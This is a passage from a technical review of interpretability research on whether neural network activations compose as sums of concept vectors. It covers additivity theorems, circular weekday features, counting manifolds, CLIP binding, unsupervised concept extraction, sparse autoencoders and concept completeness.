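- **Transferability:** readouts trained on any permitted set of combinations must classify all combinations correctly.
- **Stability:** readouts trained on different permitted sets must assign the same probabilities to the concepts for every input.

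Transferability implies divisibility, but they list divisibility separately because it limits how small the activation space can be. Stability is the most demanding of the three because it concerns the exact probabilities, not only which concept is most probable.

The theorem covers attributes with two concepts each and readouts trained by gradient descent on the usual classification loss. The permitted training sets can be all those with 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, just over half of the total. Alternatively, they can be the much smaller sets that contain one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. If the three requirements hold, every activation z must be a sum with one part per attribute:

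z = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

Here u₁ depends only on the colour, u₂ only on the shape, and so on. The difference between the vectors for "red" and "blue" must also be orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "cube" and "sphere", but the vectors for "red" and "blue" can be at any angle to each other. In this setting, sums with orthogonal differences are also sufficient for the readouts to generalise.

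### The idea of the proof

When a flat boundary can separate two classes, gradient descent approaches the boundary with the widest margin. This boundary is perpendicular to the shortest line between the two classes, where each class includes all weighted averages of its examples.

One permitted training set contains a red cube, a red sphere and a blue cube. The blue cube is its only blue example, so it lies at the edge of the margin, and we can fix the scale so that its colour score is −1. Each of the four objects is the only example of its colour in some permitted training set, and stability requires the readout to be the same for all of these sets. All red objects must therefore score exactly 1 for colour and all blue objects −1, whatever their shape. The same argument applies to shape.

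The shortest line from the blue cube to the red examples could end at the red cube or partway toward the red sphere. If it ended partway, the step from blue to red would also move the shape score toward "sphere". If we instead train on the blue cube, the blue sphere and the red cube, the readout is the same by stability, so the shortest line from the red cube to the blue examples must be the same step in reverse, which would move the shape score away from "sphere". But no mixture of a blue cube and a blue sphere is further from "sphere" than the blue cube itself. Both lines must therefore end at the cubes.

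A given change of colour therefore moves the activation by the same vector whatever the shape, so each activation is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Changing the colour doesn't affect the shape score, so the vector for a change of colour is also at right angles to the vector for a change of shape.

The four objects in the table show what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose their first coordinate is 1 for red and −1 for blue. The sign of the first coordinate then gives the colour and the sign of the second gives the shape, so hand-picked linear readouts classify all four objects correctly. But a colour readout trained on the red cube, the red sphere and the blue sphere draws a slanted boundary between the red sphere at (1, −1) and the blue sphere at (−1, −3). This readout gives the blue cube the same score as the red sphere and so labels it red.

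### How many dimensions combinations need

Uselis and colleagues also prove that linear readouts can classify all nᵏ combinations only if the activations have at least k dimensions, regardless of the number of concepts per attribute. For example, three dimensions are enough for three attributes with 12 concepts each, or 1,728 combinations. This minimum is why the single neuron for "French" and "dog" in the first section could not work for every text.

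If each readout may produce only two scores, one when its concept is present and another when it is absent, the minimum is 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions for k attributes with n concepts each. For six attributes with ten concepts each, that is 55 dimensions instead of 6.

A network in superposition, with more attributes than dimensions, can therefore meet the theorem's conditions only approximately.

### How additive are real image networks?

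Uselis and colleagues tested three families of image networks: CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match pictures with captions, and DINO, which learns from pictures alone. They used three collections of pictures, each containing every combination of its chosen concepts. One of them, PUG-Animal, combines 68 animal characters with 64 backgrounds, three sizes and three textures.

They found each concept's part by averaging the activations of all pictures with that concept. They then rebuilt each activation as a sum of these parts and computed R², the share of variation that the sums account for. Before rebuilding the activations, they kept only the directions that the linear readouts use and rescaled the activations to have the same variance in every direction. In one of their artificial examples, the activations contain no information about one of the two attributes, but without rescaling R² is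 still 0.99 because the other attribute dominates the variation. After rescaling, R² drops to 0.56.

The trained networks had an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for random baselines, and every trained network scored higher than the baseline on the same collection. The directions of concepts from different attributes had an average absolute cosine of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. Within an attribute, the average was about 0.54. Concepts from different attributes are close to orthogonal, but the sums are far from exact. At an R² of 0.5, the typical error is about 71 per cent as large as the typical distance of an activation from the mean.

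Uselis and colleagues trained readouts on a tenth of all combinations and tested them on others. Networks with a higher R² recognised more of the unfamiliar combinations. This agrees with the theorem, although some other factor may make a network score higher on both measures.

The theorem depends heavily on stability. Without it, linear readouts can be perfect while the activations are far from sums, and Uselis and colleagues construct examples with an R² as low as 0.32. They describe stability as an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice, and have not yet worked out what approximate stability would imply. They also retrain only the readouts, whereas a real network learns its activations from a single set of data.

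The theorem's restriction to linear readouts is just as important for explanations. The restriction is reasonable for the final vector of an image network, which people often use with linear classifiers. For a middle layer, the readout is the rest of the network, which is nonlinear, so the theorem gives no reason to expect sums in that layer.

### Weekdays on a circle

A representation can be an exact sum of one vector per attribute even if the vectors for an attribute's different values don't lie along a single direction. As an attribute such as colour or position varies, its vector can trace any shape within its own subspace. In one CLIP model, Uselis and colleagues found that the vector for an object's orientation follows a gentle curve in two dimensions.

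Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when such a part is a single feature of several dimensions. It is reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into independent pieces, such as latitude and longitude, or into pieces that never occur together, such as the breeds of dogs. If neither is possible, it is irreducible. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure degrees of reducibility. They replace the usual sum of single directions with a sum of small subspaces:

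a = V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + …

Each f can now be a list of several numbers, and the matrix V places that list in the activation space.

To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE vectors that point in similar directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. For some groups in GPT-2 and the larger model Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months appeared in calendar order around a circle. They found few interpretable cases and don't know why they didn't find more. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, those for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th by their measure of irreducibility.

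Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, with Monday at (1, 0). A concept vector for "Monday" gives Tuesday and Sunday the same score, 0.62, so the score doesn't distinguish the day after Monday from the day before. Adding a fixed vector also can't represent "two days later." The step from Monday to Wednesday is about (−1.22, 0.97), but adding it to Thursday gives a point still closest to Thursday rather than Saturday. Rotating by two sevenths of a full turn would give the right day every time.

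Engels and colleagues tested whether the models use the circle with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B completed 31 of 49 such prompts correctly and GPT-2 only 8, even though GPT-2 has the circle too. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the researchers moved the activation to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Later layers therefore get the day from the circle. The experiment doesn't show that those layers add days by rotation, and Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that Llama uses base-10 addition for cyclic concepts.

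### Is anything between Monday and Tuesday?

Engels and colleagues also found that the representation of "very early on Monday" lies slightly toward Sunday and that of "very late on Monday" slightly toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) reproduced these shifts but interpreted them differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar-sized shifts.

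They then had the model complete sentences like "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next day on the circle changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle, from "late" to "early" or back, changed it by one to two hours. 99.8 per cent of the variation between clock times lay outside the plane of the circle. Time of day and day of the week are therefore nearly orthogonal parts of a sum, much as the theorem suggests.

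When Gupta and colleagues moved activations around the circle in an early layer, the later activations also changed unevenly, hardly at all near each of the seven days and quickly in between. When they did the same in a late layer, the output changed smoothly, which they think explains why Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues had found smooth changes earlier in 2026. Expressions of uncertainty didn't fill the gaps between days either. With "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", activations mostly stayed near the direction of one of the two days and moved toward the centre.

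Tests on ordinary text gave further evidence for sums. Activations for the same weekday typically varied between web excerpts by 0.65 times the circle's radius. Gupta and colleagues put all seven weekdays into each excerpt in turn and subtracted the excerpt's average. This reduced the scatter to 0.23 times the radius, so most of the scatter came from a shift that the context adds equally to every weekday.

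On this evidence, seven separate concept vectors describe the weekdays rather well, with the strength of each vector indicating how certain that day is. They leave out only the calendar order. But weekdays are discrete, so this result may not extend to continuous properties such as colour. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity is not yet a proven sign of a genuine state.

### A curve for counting characters

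Continuous or nearly continuous quantities are a harder case. For example, a language model reading text with a fixed line width has to keep count of the characters in the current line to predict where it ends. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this.

When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and describing 95 per cent of their variation took six dimensions. The activation therefore doesn't just move along a single "count" direction as the line gets longer. A linear readout can still predict the count very well, with an R² of 0.985, much as height alone tells you which step of a spiral staircase you are on.

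The curve is a compromise between a straight line, on which 150 counts would be hard to tell apart, and 150 orthogonal directions, which would use too many dimensions. Its twists are also useful for computation. Some attention heads, which compare activations at different positions in the text, rotate the curve for the current count to line up with the curve for the line width at a certain offset, so that the match is strongest when the line is nearly full. An explanation with a single "count" direction would predict the count correctly but leave out this mechanism.

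Gurnee and colleagues intervened on these six dimensions to check that the model uses them. Removing them mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks. Within these dimensions, replacing the average for one count with the average for another was enough to change where the model broke the line.

A sparse dictionary can still describe the curve with ten features, each active over a range such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65 characters. Usually two are active at once, and their weighted sum closely approximates the curve. But the exact character count depends on the relative strengths of neighbouring features, so describing each feature separately is a clumsy way to explain one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "complexity tax". T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* describes similar features in openly available models, which rise and fall with position instead of following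 a linear trend.

Different quantities again combine as a sum, even though neither quantity is represented along a single direction. The number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word lie in nearly orthogonal subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

### Which colour belongs to which object in CLIP

Plain sums run into the binding problem from the previous section when a scene contains several objects. CLIP, which matches a picture to a caption by the cosine similarity of their vectors, seemed to be a clear example. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, 2025) tested whether CLIP could pick the correct caption over one with the attributes swapped. For a picture of an orange square and a blue triangle, the swapped caption would be "a blue square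 and an orange triangle". CLIP chose correctly 56 per cent of the time for simple shapes and 50 to 51 per cent of the time for two sets of animal pictures. Guessing would be correct 50 per cent of the time.

They then examined the picture and caption vectors separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear readout to predict its colour or other attribute in scenes with two objects, and tested it on pairings left out of training. The readouts were right 95 to 99 per cent of the time for pictures and 99 to 100 per cent for captions.

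Koishigarina and colleagues compare this with random guessing among all the attributes, which gives 12 or 25 per cent. A fairer baseline is about 50 per cent, because a readout that knows both colours in a scene, but not which belongs to the cube, can guess between the two. They also trained control networks to detect which attributes are present without linking them to objects. Readouts on these networks reached 66 per cent for pictures and 85 per cent for captions, so part of the success with captions may not need learned binding. The gap for pictures, 66 against 96 per cent, is much harder to explain without it.

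CLIP's vectors for such scenes must contain more than a sum of concept vectors, because a readout from a plain sum could only guess between the two colours. The size of this extra component is unclear. A trained readout can amplify a small component, whereas cosine similarity gives it little weight. The picture and caption vectors may also store the pairing in different directions. In support of this, Koishigarina and colleagues improved CLIP's choices without changing the network, by training a single linear map on the caption vectors with attribute-swapped captions as wrong answers.

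A list of separate directions for colours and objects could therefore explain CLIP's matching fairly well, because the matching makes so little use of which colour goes with which object. The list would be a poor explanation of another system that takes CLIP's picture vectors as input and learns its own readout, since that system could tell an orange square from a blue one in scenes where the listed directions are not enough to distinguish them.

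## Do automatically extracted concepts compose?

The tests in the previous section used labels to fit or average a vector for each concept. PCA, k-means and similar methods use only the activations, so they could miss vectors that add up even if the network has them. Stein and colleagues believe they were the first to test this. They also proposed Compositional Concept Extraction (CCE), which searches for whole attributes instead of single concepts.

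### Data and measures

Stein and colleagues used three small datasets in which every item has one concept from each of two attributes. CLEVR has 1,001 computer-generated pictures of single objects in three colours and three shapes. CUB has 261 photographs of birds in three colours and three sizes. Truth has 1,125 statements about animals, companies or inventions, some true and some false. They took activations from CLIP for the pictures and from Llama-2 13B Chat, a 2023 language model, for the statements. As a reference, they computed a label-based vector for each concept by averaging the activations of all items with that label.

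Average precision is one of three measures used to compare the extraction methods. A linear model receives an item's concept scores for, say, "red" and "sphere" and predicts whether the item is a red sphere. Average precision is 1 if the model ranks all red spheres above everything else, and about 0.11 if the ranking is random and the nine combinations are equally common.

The compositionality score is a distance, so lower is better:

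score = average over all activations z of min ‖z − (λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂)‖, with λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0

Here v₁ and v₂ are the extracted vectors for the item's two concepts. This score keeps those vectors fixed and fits separate weights for each activation, whereas tree reconstruction error fits the vectors themselves. The remaining measure is the cosine similarity between each extracted vector and its label-based counterpart.

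Precision and distance can both be perfect even when the sum of the concept vectors misrepresents the object. In the section on composition, the skewed vectors (1, 0.9) for "red" and (0.9, −1) for "sphere" had a sum that represented colour and almost nothing of shape. With unequal weights, they still rebuild the red sphere exactly, and the same is true for the other three objects, so the distance is zero. A linear model can also learn those weights, which gives perfect precision. Only the cosine, which is 0.74 instead of 1, reveals the problem.

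### One attribute at a time

CCE needs to know in advance how many attributes to look for, how many concepts each attribute has and how many dimensions its subspace has. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a random subspace and project all activations onto it.
2. Group the projections with spherical k-means, which compares directions and ignores lengths.
3. Keep the groups fixed and turn the subspace slightly, so that the groups become tighter and further apart.
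4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until they settle. The centres of the groups are the concepts of one attribute.
5. Subtract from every activation its component in this subspace, and start again for the next attribute.

Step 3 uses the silhouette score. For each point, this score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other points in its group and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other group. Step 3 also rewards subspaces in which each group's centre has the same direction as the group's average in the full space. When Stein and colleagues left this reward out, the cosine similarity with the label-based vectors on CLEVR fell from 0.99 to 0.78.

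The four objects from the earlier example are at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), where the first number encodes colour and the second shape. Projected onto the horizontal axis, they form two perfectly tight groups, with both red objects at 1 and both blue ones at −1. On the diagonal through (1, 1), the red cube lands on 1.41, the blue sphere on −1.41, and the other two objects on 0, so no division into two groups is tight. CCE therefore selects the colour axis or the shape axis over any direction in between. PCA does not single out either axis, because these four points vary equally in every direction. K-means with four centres would place one on each object and find "red cube" but not "red".

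If CCE finds colour first, step 5 sets the first coordinate of every object to zero, and only shape is left to find. Its attributes are orthogonal because, after the subtraction, neither the activations nor their averages have any component in the old subspace. CCE doesn't constrain the angles between concept vectors within a subspace. Three equally common colours might lie 120 degrees apart, with a cosine of −0.5 between any two. PCA would force these three vectors to be orthogonal too, while k-means doesn't enforce orthogonality anywhere.

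The search is slow. CCE took 191 seconds on CLEVR, compared with 0.02 seconds for k-means, and more than two hours on a collection of about 19,000 newsgroup posts.

### What the tables show

The comparison also included random vectors and a version of non-negative factorisation in which only the strengths must be non-negative.

| Vectors | Precision, CLEVR | Precision, CUB | Precision, Truth | Cosine, CLEVR | Cosine, CUB | Cosine, Truth |
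|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-based | 1.000 | 0.808 | 0.625 | – | – | – |
| PCA | 0.981 | 0.663 | 0.467 | 0.580 | 0.503 | 0.459 |
| K-means | 0.834 | 0.651 | 0.551 | 0.728 | 0.719 | 0.648 |
| Dictionary learning | 0.891 | 0.650 | 0.533 | 0.745 | 0.661 | 0.686 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.780 | 0.629 | 0.525 | 0.732 | 0.696 | 0.673 |
| Random | 0.568 | 0.445 | 0.461 | 0.059 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
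| CCE | 1.000 | 0.648 | 0.545 | 0.992 | 0.770 | 0.804 |

On CLEVR, CCE recovers the label-based vectors almost exactly. That is impressive for a method without labels, although it was given the number of concepts per attribute (three). The text of the paper gives the label-based precision as 0.971, not 1.000. With a different image network, a vision transformer, CCE again had perfect precision on CLEVR, while PCA had 0.90. With ResNet-50, an older design, CCE's lead was smaller, with 0.92 against 0.90 for PCA.

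CCE's advantage in precision disappears on real data. On CUB, CCE is slightly below PCA, k-means and dictionary learning, and on Truth it is slightly below k-means. Even the label-based vectors reach only 0.625 on Truth, so better extraction alone might not help much there. PCA is hardly better than random vectors on Truth. Random vectors also do surprisingly well on CLEVR, so a precision of 0.5 or 0.6 is weak evidence of composition.

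The case for CCE on real data therefore depends on cosine and distance. The cosines on Truth are hard to interpret because a breakdown by concept in the paper's appendix is inconsistent with the main table. In the breakdown, dictionary learning averages 0.89 and CCE averages 0.83.

Random vectors reconstruct almost nothing, so their distance (4.925 on CLEVR) is roughly the length of a typical activation. The label-based vectors reduce this distance to 3.162, so they account for about 59 per cent of the squared length on CLEVR, compared with only 28 per cent on CUB and 26 per cent on Truth. The rest presumably reflects what the two labels leave out, such as a bird's pose or the wording of a statement.

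CCE matches the label-based vectors on CLEVR (3.163) and has a lower distance on the other two datasets, with 0.459 against 0.462 on CUB and 3.689 against 3.743 on Truth, though the CUB difference is within the variation between runs. K-means and dictionary learning also beat the label-based vectors on Truth. The label-based vectors, which Stein and colleagues call the "ground truth", are therefore not the best possible score. The average of all true statements may not be the vector that best reconstructs them, and another vector can lower the distance by partly capturing something else that varies among them.

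### Good concepts that don't combine?

Stein and colleagues conclude that a method can find good single concepts that fail to compose. For example, they tested non-negative factorisation on CLEVR. For each concept, they took the extracted vector that best separated items with the concept from items without it, and measured how often an item with the concept scored higher than one without it. The average was 90.7 per cent, but the precision for combinations was only 0.780.

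However, that average combines nearly perfect results for shapes with 79 to 84 per cent for colours. Poor colour vectors could explain much of the lost precision, so the result is not clear evidence that accurate concepts compose badly. K-means also did poorly on colours, but some of its centres separated the red, green and blue cubes from everything else almost perfectly. It seems to have found combinations of colour and shape, as in the example with four objects.

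On larger datasets without suitable labels, Stein and colleagues added pairs of CCE's vectors and inspected the items that scored highest on the sum. "White birds" plus "birds in hands" gave white birds in hands. They also had OpenAI's GPT-4o name some of the concepts in ordinary photographs, with mixed results. "Dogs" and "sleeping in various environments" combined into "sleeping dogs", but "waterfront structures and transportation" and "outdoor activities and wildlife" combined into "British heritage and infrastructure".

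They also trained linear classifiers on the concept scores. CCE beat the best of the other extractors by less than one percentage point on three datasets. On the newsgroup posts, it lost to two of the other extractors by about half a point or less.

### Orthogonality without composition

In all three datasets, label-based vectors from different attributes were roughly orthogonal, while vectors from the same attribute were not. Stein and colleagues try to explain this pattern with a theorem. They assume the vector for each combination, such as "red cube", is an independent draw from a normal distribution with the same variance in every direction. The vector for "red" is then the average of the vectors for red objects of every shape, minus the average of all the combination vectors.

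Within a single attribute, algebra alone shows that a nonzero "red" cannot be orthogonal to both "green" and "blue". The subtraction makes red + green + blue = 0, so "red" would also have to be orthogonal to green + blue, which equals −red. Orthogonality between attributes comes from the high dimension, because two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d in absolute value, or 0.03 for 1,000 dimensions.

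A code that gives each combination of attributes an independent random vector is not compositional, because its vectors for "red cube" and "red sphere" have nothing in common. The average vectors for colours and shapes are still orthogonal under such a code, so orthogonality between attributes is not evidence that combinations are sums of their attribute vectors.

Once we subtract the overall average, the nine random combination vectors in this case have eight independent components. Three colour vectors that sum to zero supply two of them, and three shape vectors supply two more. Sums of colour and shape vectors can therefore account for only 4/8, or half, of the variation between the combinations. With eight colours and eight shapes, the share falls to 14/63, or 22 per cent. Stein and colleagues add a corollary that composition holds with high probability, but its proof shows only that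 a combination's vector overlaps with the vectors of its two concepts.

Uselis and colleagues found attributes much closer to orthogonal in trained networks than in one with random weights, so high dimension only partly explains the orthogonality in real networks. Their theorem is also a better argument for CCE's design, because it implies that concepts add together as well as being orthogonal. A test of whether a network composes concepts should compare the share of variation that sums explain with the share they would explain for random vectors.

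### When concepts occur together

Averages by label have another weakness, which *ConceptBasis* (2026) addresses. If two concepts often occur together, the average for each includes some of the other. Suppose 80 per cent of the red objects in the example are spheres, 80 per cent of the blue ones are cubes, and the two colours are equally common. The average red object is then at (1, −0.6) and the average sphere at (0.6, −1). The cosine between these vectors is 0.88, even though colour and shape are orthogonal in the activations. Researchers can avoid such correlations in CLEVR's artificial scenes, but probably not in photographs of real birds.

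The remedy is to estimate the difference that one concept makes while the others stay the same. Red minus blue is (2, 0) among spheres and among cubes, so the correlation no longer affects the estimate. This requires labeling every picture for every concept. *ConceptBasis* obtains the labels by automatically collecting visual tags, merging similar ones and checking each picture against the resulting list.

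Its practical test of composition adds up the vectors for ten attributes of a picture and uses the sum to search for that picture among pictures of kinds of objects that weren't used to build the vectors. The right picture was among the first five results 72.8 per cent of the time, up from 62.0 per cent. Unlike the compositionality score, this test doesn't fit separate weights to each activation.

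Uneven data also affected CCE. The more red objects Stein and colleagues removed from CLEVR, the less similar the "red" concept that CCE found was to the label-based vector.

### Finding all subspaces at once

Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, look for much the same structure as CCE, in which mutually exclusive features share a subspace and different groups occupy orthogonal subspaces. They argue that this arrangement is useful to a network because features that never occur together can overlap without causing errors, while features that often occur together need separate directions.

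Their method rotates the whole activation space and cuts it into blocks of coordinates. It chooses the rotation that brings each activation as close as possible to its nearest neighbour within every block. In the example with four objects, a cut into colour and shape gives every object a neighbour at distance zero in each block, but a cut along the diagonals doesn't. The method starts with small blocks and merges any two that share too much information, so nobody has to specify the number of attributes beforehand.

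In an artificial network with two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, this procedure separated the groups almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn then applied the procedure to GPT-2 Small, where earlier research had worked out how the model performs certain tasks. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time with those from another input and measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. The procedure averaged 0.71, compared with at most 0.38 for PCA and 0.21 for a random rotation.

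Dividing activation space into any set of orthogonal blocks makes each activation an exact sum of its parts, so that sum is not evidence that the concepts compose. The intervention does provide evidence, because it tests whether a variable the model is known to use has its own subspace.

### Concepts from one picture

CCE needs many pictures that share a concept. *Intrinsic Concept Extraction Based on Compositional Interpretability* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) builds on CCE's definition of composition but extracts concepts from a single picture, using a model that generates images from text. Its method, HyperExpress, learns one vector for each object and others for the object's attributes, such as colour and material. For a picture of a golden robot, the vectors might represent "robot", "metal" and "gold".

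HyperExpress places the vectors in hyperbolic space, a curved space that suits hierarchies because its volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre. Training separates objects from attributes and keeps each attribute inside a cone assigned to its object. A final projection maps the vectors to a flat space, where ordinary addition works.

On a standard benchmark, HyperExpress identified the right concept first 50.4 per cent of the time, compared with 32.5 per cent for ICE, an earlier method that also extracts both objects and attributes. But on the benchmark's most direct measure of composition, how closely images generated from the combined concepts resemble the original, HyperExpress scored lower than ICE (0.786 against 0.822). Shi and colleagues accept this lower similarity in exchange for combinations that people can follow. They didn't compare HyperExpress with CCE, so it remains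 unclear whether the curved space improves on ordinary orthogonal subspaces.

### Do sparse autoencoders compose?

No published study seems to have applied Stein and colleagues' three measures to the large SAEs now used on language models. Ma and colleagues point out that the usual evaluations cover reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability, but not whether features that people have described separately can be combined.

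Some benchmarks report a "feature composition" score that measures redundancy between features rather than whether they compose. *C²R* (2026), a method for training SAEs, computes it by finding each feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature and averaging these values. Lower scores are better. A dictionary with accurate vectors for "red" and "orange", 45 degrees apart, would score worse than the same dictionary without "orange".

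In the closest test, Bolik and colleagues compared the features active on a noun such as "shovel" with those active on the same noun in "yellow shovel". They built 200 series of phrases with up to five adjectives and tested SAEs for GPT-2, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and five sizes of Gemma 3. By the set-based definition given earlier, an adjective should add features and remove none, but typically 20 to 60 per cent of the noun's features switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives.

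The loss of features may be less serious than it sounds. In the middle layers of the Gemma model examined most closely, roughly 60 per cent of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer, so the network may already have used them. Counting active features also ignores how strong they originally were. The network may also represent a yellow shovel as something other than "yellow" plus "shovel", in which case the SAE's features would correctly reflect the change. Still, in the same kind of test on artificial activations, where the true features do add, the overlap with the expected set was mostly 80 to 100 per cent. Anyone who uses the features for "shovel" to explain "yellow shovel" will get a substantial part of the list wrong.

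SAEs can also merge concepts that ought to stay separate. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes how "blue" and "square" in a small SAE can become "blue square" in a larger one. To split such features, the researchers trained a second SAE on the feature vectors of the first. It rebuilt each vector from an average of about four of its 2,304 entries, and these entries were interpretable. The vectors of merged features therefore seem to be roughly sums of vectors for simpler concepts, even when the first SAE has no separate features for those concepts.

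Several newer training methods try to prevent merging. *MetaSAEs* (2026) penalizes any feature that can be rebuilt as a sparse sum of features from a small second dictionary, which directly targets merged features like "blue square". *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) pushes its top-level features toward orthogonality to encourage composition, though the random vectors above show that orthogonality doesn't guarantee composition.

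Merging may also become less of a problem as dictionaries grow. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) imagine somebody who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and invents the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until a tree appears alone and has to be described as "sidewalktree" plus "nosidewalk". More generally, they prove that if activations are exact sparse sums of basic features that occur in all combinations, a smaller dictionary can remain exact only by using at least twice as many features for some inputs.

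In SAEs trained on two text-embedding models, about 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 entries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 entries. Some broad features disappeared at medium sizes and returned at larger ones. A merged feature could also persist across sizes, so these matches support the theory but do not show that the features are basic.

The proof depends on the tree sometimes appearing alone. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi et al., 2026) tested what happens when the training data lack some combinations of concepts. In its simplest artificial example, concept 1 occurs with concept 2, and concept 2 with concept 3, but concepts 1 and 3 occur together only in the test data. SAEs failed on the new combinations, and in larger versions their features were no more useful than the raw activations for predicting whether a concept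 was strongly present.

Searching for the best sparse sum for each input separately, using the true dictionary, gave predictions that were about 97 per cent accurate, so the new combinations were not inherently too hard. The same search with the SAE's dictionary helped very little, which means the main problem was the directions of the learned vectors rather than how the encoder assigned strengths. Barin-Pacela and colleagues could not repeat this test on a real language model because no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in ordinary text.

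## Do the concepts account for the whole output?

Concepts can combine well and still leave out something the network relies on. For example, ten concepts may each raise the score for "zebra" but together be insufficient to predict when the network will answer "zebra". *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) therefore proposes measuring the completeness of a set of concepts by how well the network's prediction can be recovered from the concept scores alone.

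### From concept scores back to a prediction

We again split the network as f(x) = h(g(x)), where g(x) is the activation and h is the rest of the network. Yeh and colleagues compute the cosine score of every concept on every part of the input, such as a patch of a picture, and set scores below a threshold to zero. They then train a small network q that receives only these scores, s(x), and has to produce an activation from them. The original h turns this activation into a prediction, h(q(s(x))). If A is the best accuracy that any q can reach, F is the accuracy of the original network and r is the accuracy of random guessing, then

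completeness = (A − r) / (F − r)

With 50 equally common classes, random guessing has an accuracy r of 0.02. If the network is right 90 per cent of the time and predictions from the concept scores alone can be right at most 80 per cent of the time, completeness is 0.78/0.88, or about 0.89.

The measure is based on the idea of a sufficient statistic, a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to some question. For example, to estimate a coin's bias from 100 tosses, we need only the number of heads, not the order of the tosses. Similarly, the scores of a complete set of concepts would keep everything in the activation that helps predict the output.

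Completeness measures a set of concepts as a whole. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with a model that outputs 1 if an odd number of concepts is present. If each concept independently occurs in half of all inputs, knowing which of the concepts are present, for all but one of them, doesn't help predict the output, so completeness is 0 without the last concept and 1 with it. TCAV could miss all of these concepts, since each raises the output on half of the inputs and lowers it on the other half.

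In practice, q has two layers and 500 hidden neurons, and training may not find the best q, so the true completeness can be higher than the measured score. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022) recommends labelling more concepts when the score is low. Another weakness is that A and F both measure agreement with the correct labels rather than with the network's answers. If the network is wrong on 10 pictures out of 100 and the predictions from the concepts are wrong on 10 others, completeness is 1 even though the two disagree on 20 pictures.

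### Training for completeness

Yeh and colleagues also use the measure to find concepts. They adjust the concept vectors and q together to maximise

log P(correct label) + λ₁ · (similarity of concepts to their closest patches) − λ₂ · (similarity between concepts)

The first term rewards completeness. The other two favour concepts that have clear examples and differ from one another.

PCA reaches the same goal only in a special case. Its vectors maximise a squared-error version of completeness if h preserves all distances, the network's outputs are exactly right and q is linear. Yeh and colleagues call these assumptions extremely stringent. Real networks don't preserve distances, so a close reconstruction of the activations doesn't guarantee the right output.

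They tested their method on artificial pictures with up to 15 shapes, of which only five determined the labels. Participants looked at the ten patches closest to each extracted vector and chose the shape the patches had in common. Participants found all five relevant shapes with the new method, compared with an average of 3.9 for PCA, 3.8 for k-means and 3.0 for ACE.

On photographs of 50 kinds of animals, the new method found 53 distinct concepts and had the highest completeness of the methods compared. Leaving the first term out of the training objective made completeness much lower. Ten people also tried to pick which of three patches belonged to a given concept. They were right 22 times out of 30 for the new method, only four more than the 18 for k-means, and 8 times for PCA. Guessing would give 10.

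For a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97. A high score is easy to reach here because a two-class output depends on a single number. One vector for "positive review" would also be nearly complete while explaining nothing. Yeh and colleagues also added five phrases typical of one concept to the end of each test review. Blunt criticism lowered the average score from 0.52 to 0.10 and strong praise raised it to 0.68, while random sentences left it at 0.50. The network therefore responds to such phrases, but adding them changes much more in an activation than that one concept.

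### Dividing the credit

ConceptSHAP divides the completeness of a set of concepts among its members using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing what a team has earned. Each concept's share is the average increase in completeness when it joins the set, taken over every possible order of adding the concepts one at a time. If the empty set has a completeness of 0, concept 1 alone reaches 0.6, concept 2 alone reaches 0.5 and both together reach 0.9, then concept 1's share is 0.5 and concept 2's is 0.4.

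| Order | Gain from concept 1 | Gain from concept 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, then 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2, then 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For m concepts and a completeness score η, the share of concept i is

Σ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! · [η(S and i) − η(S)]

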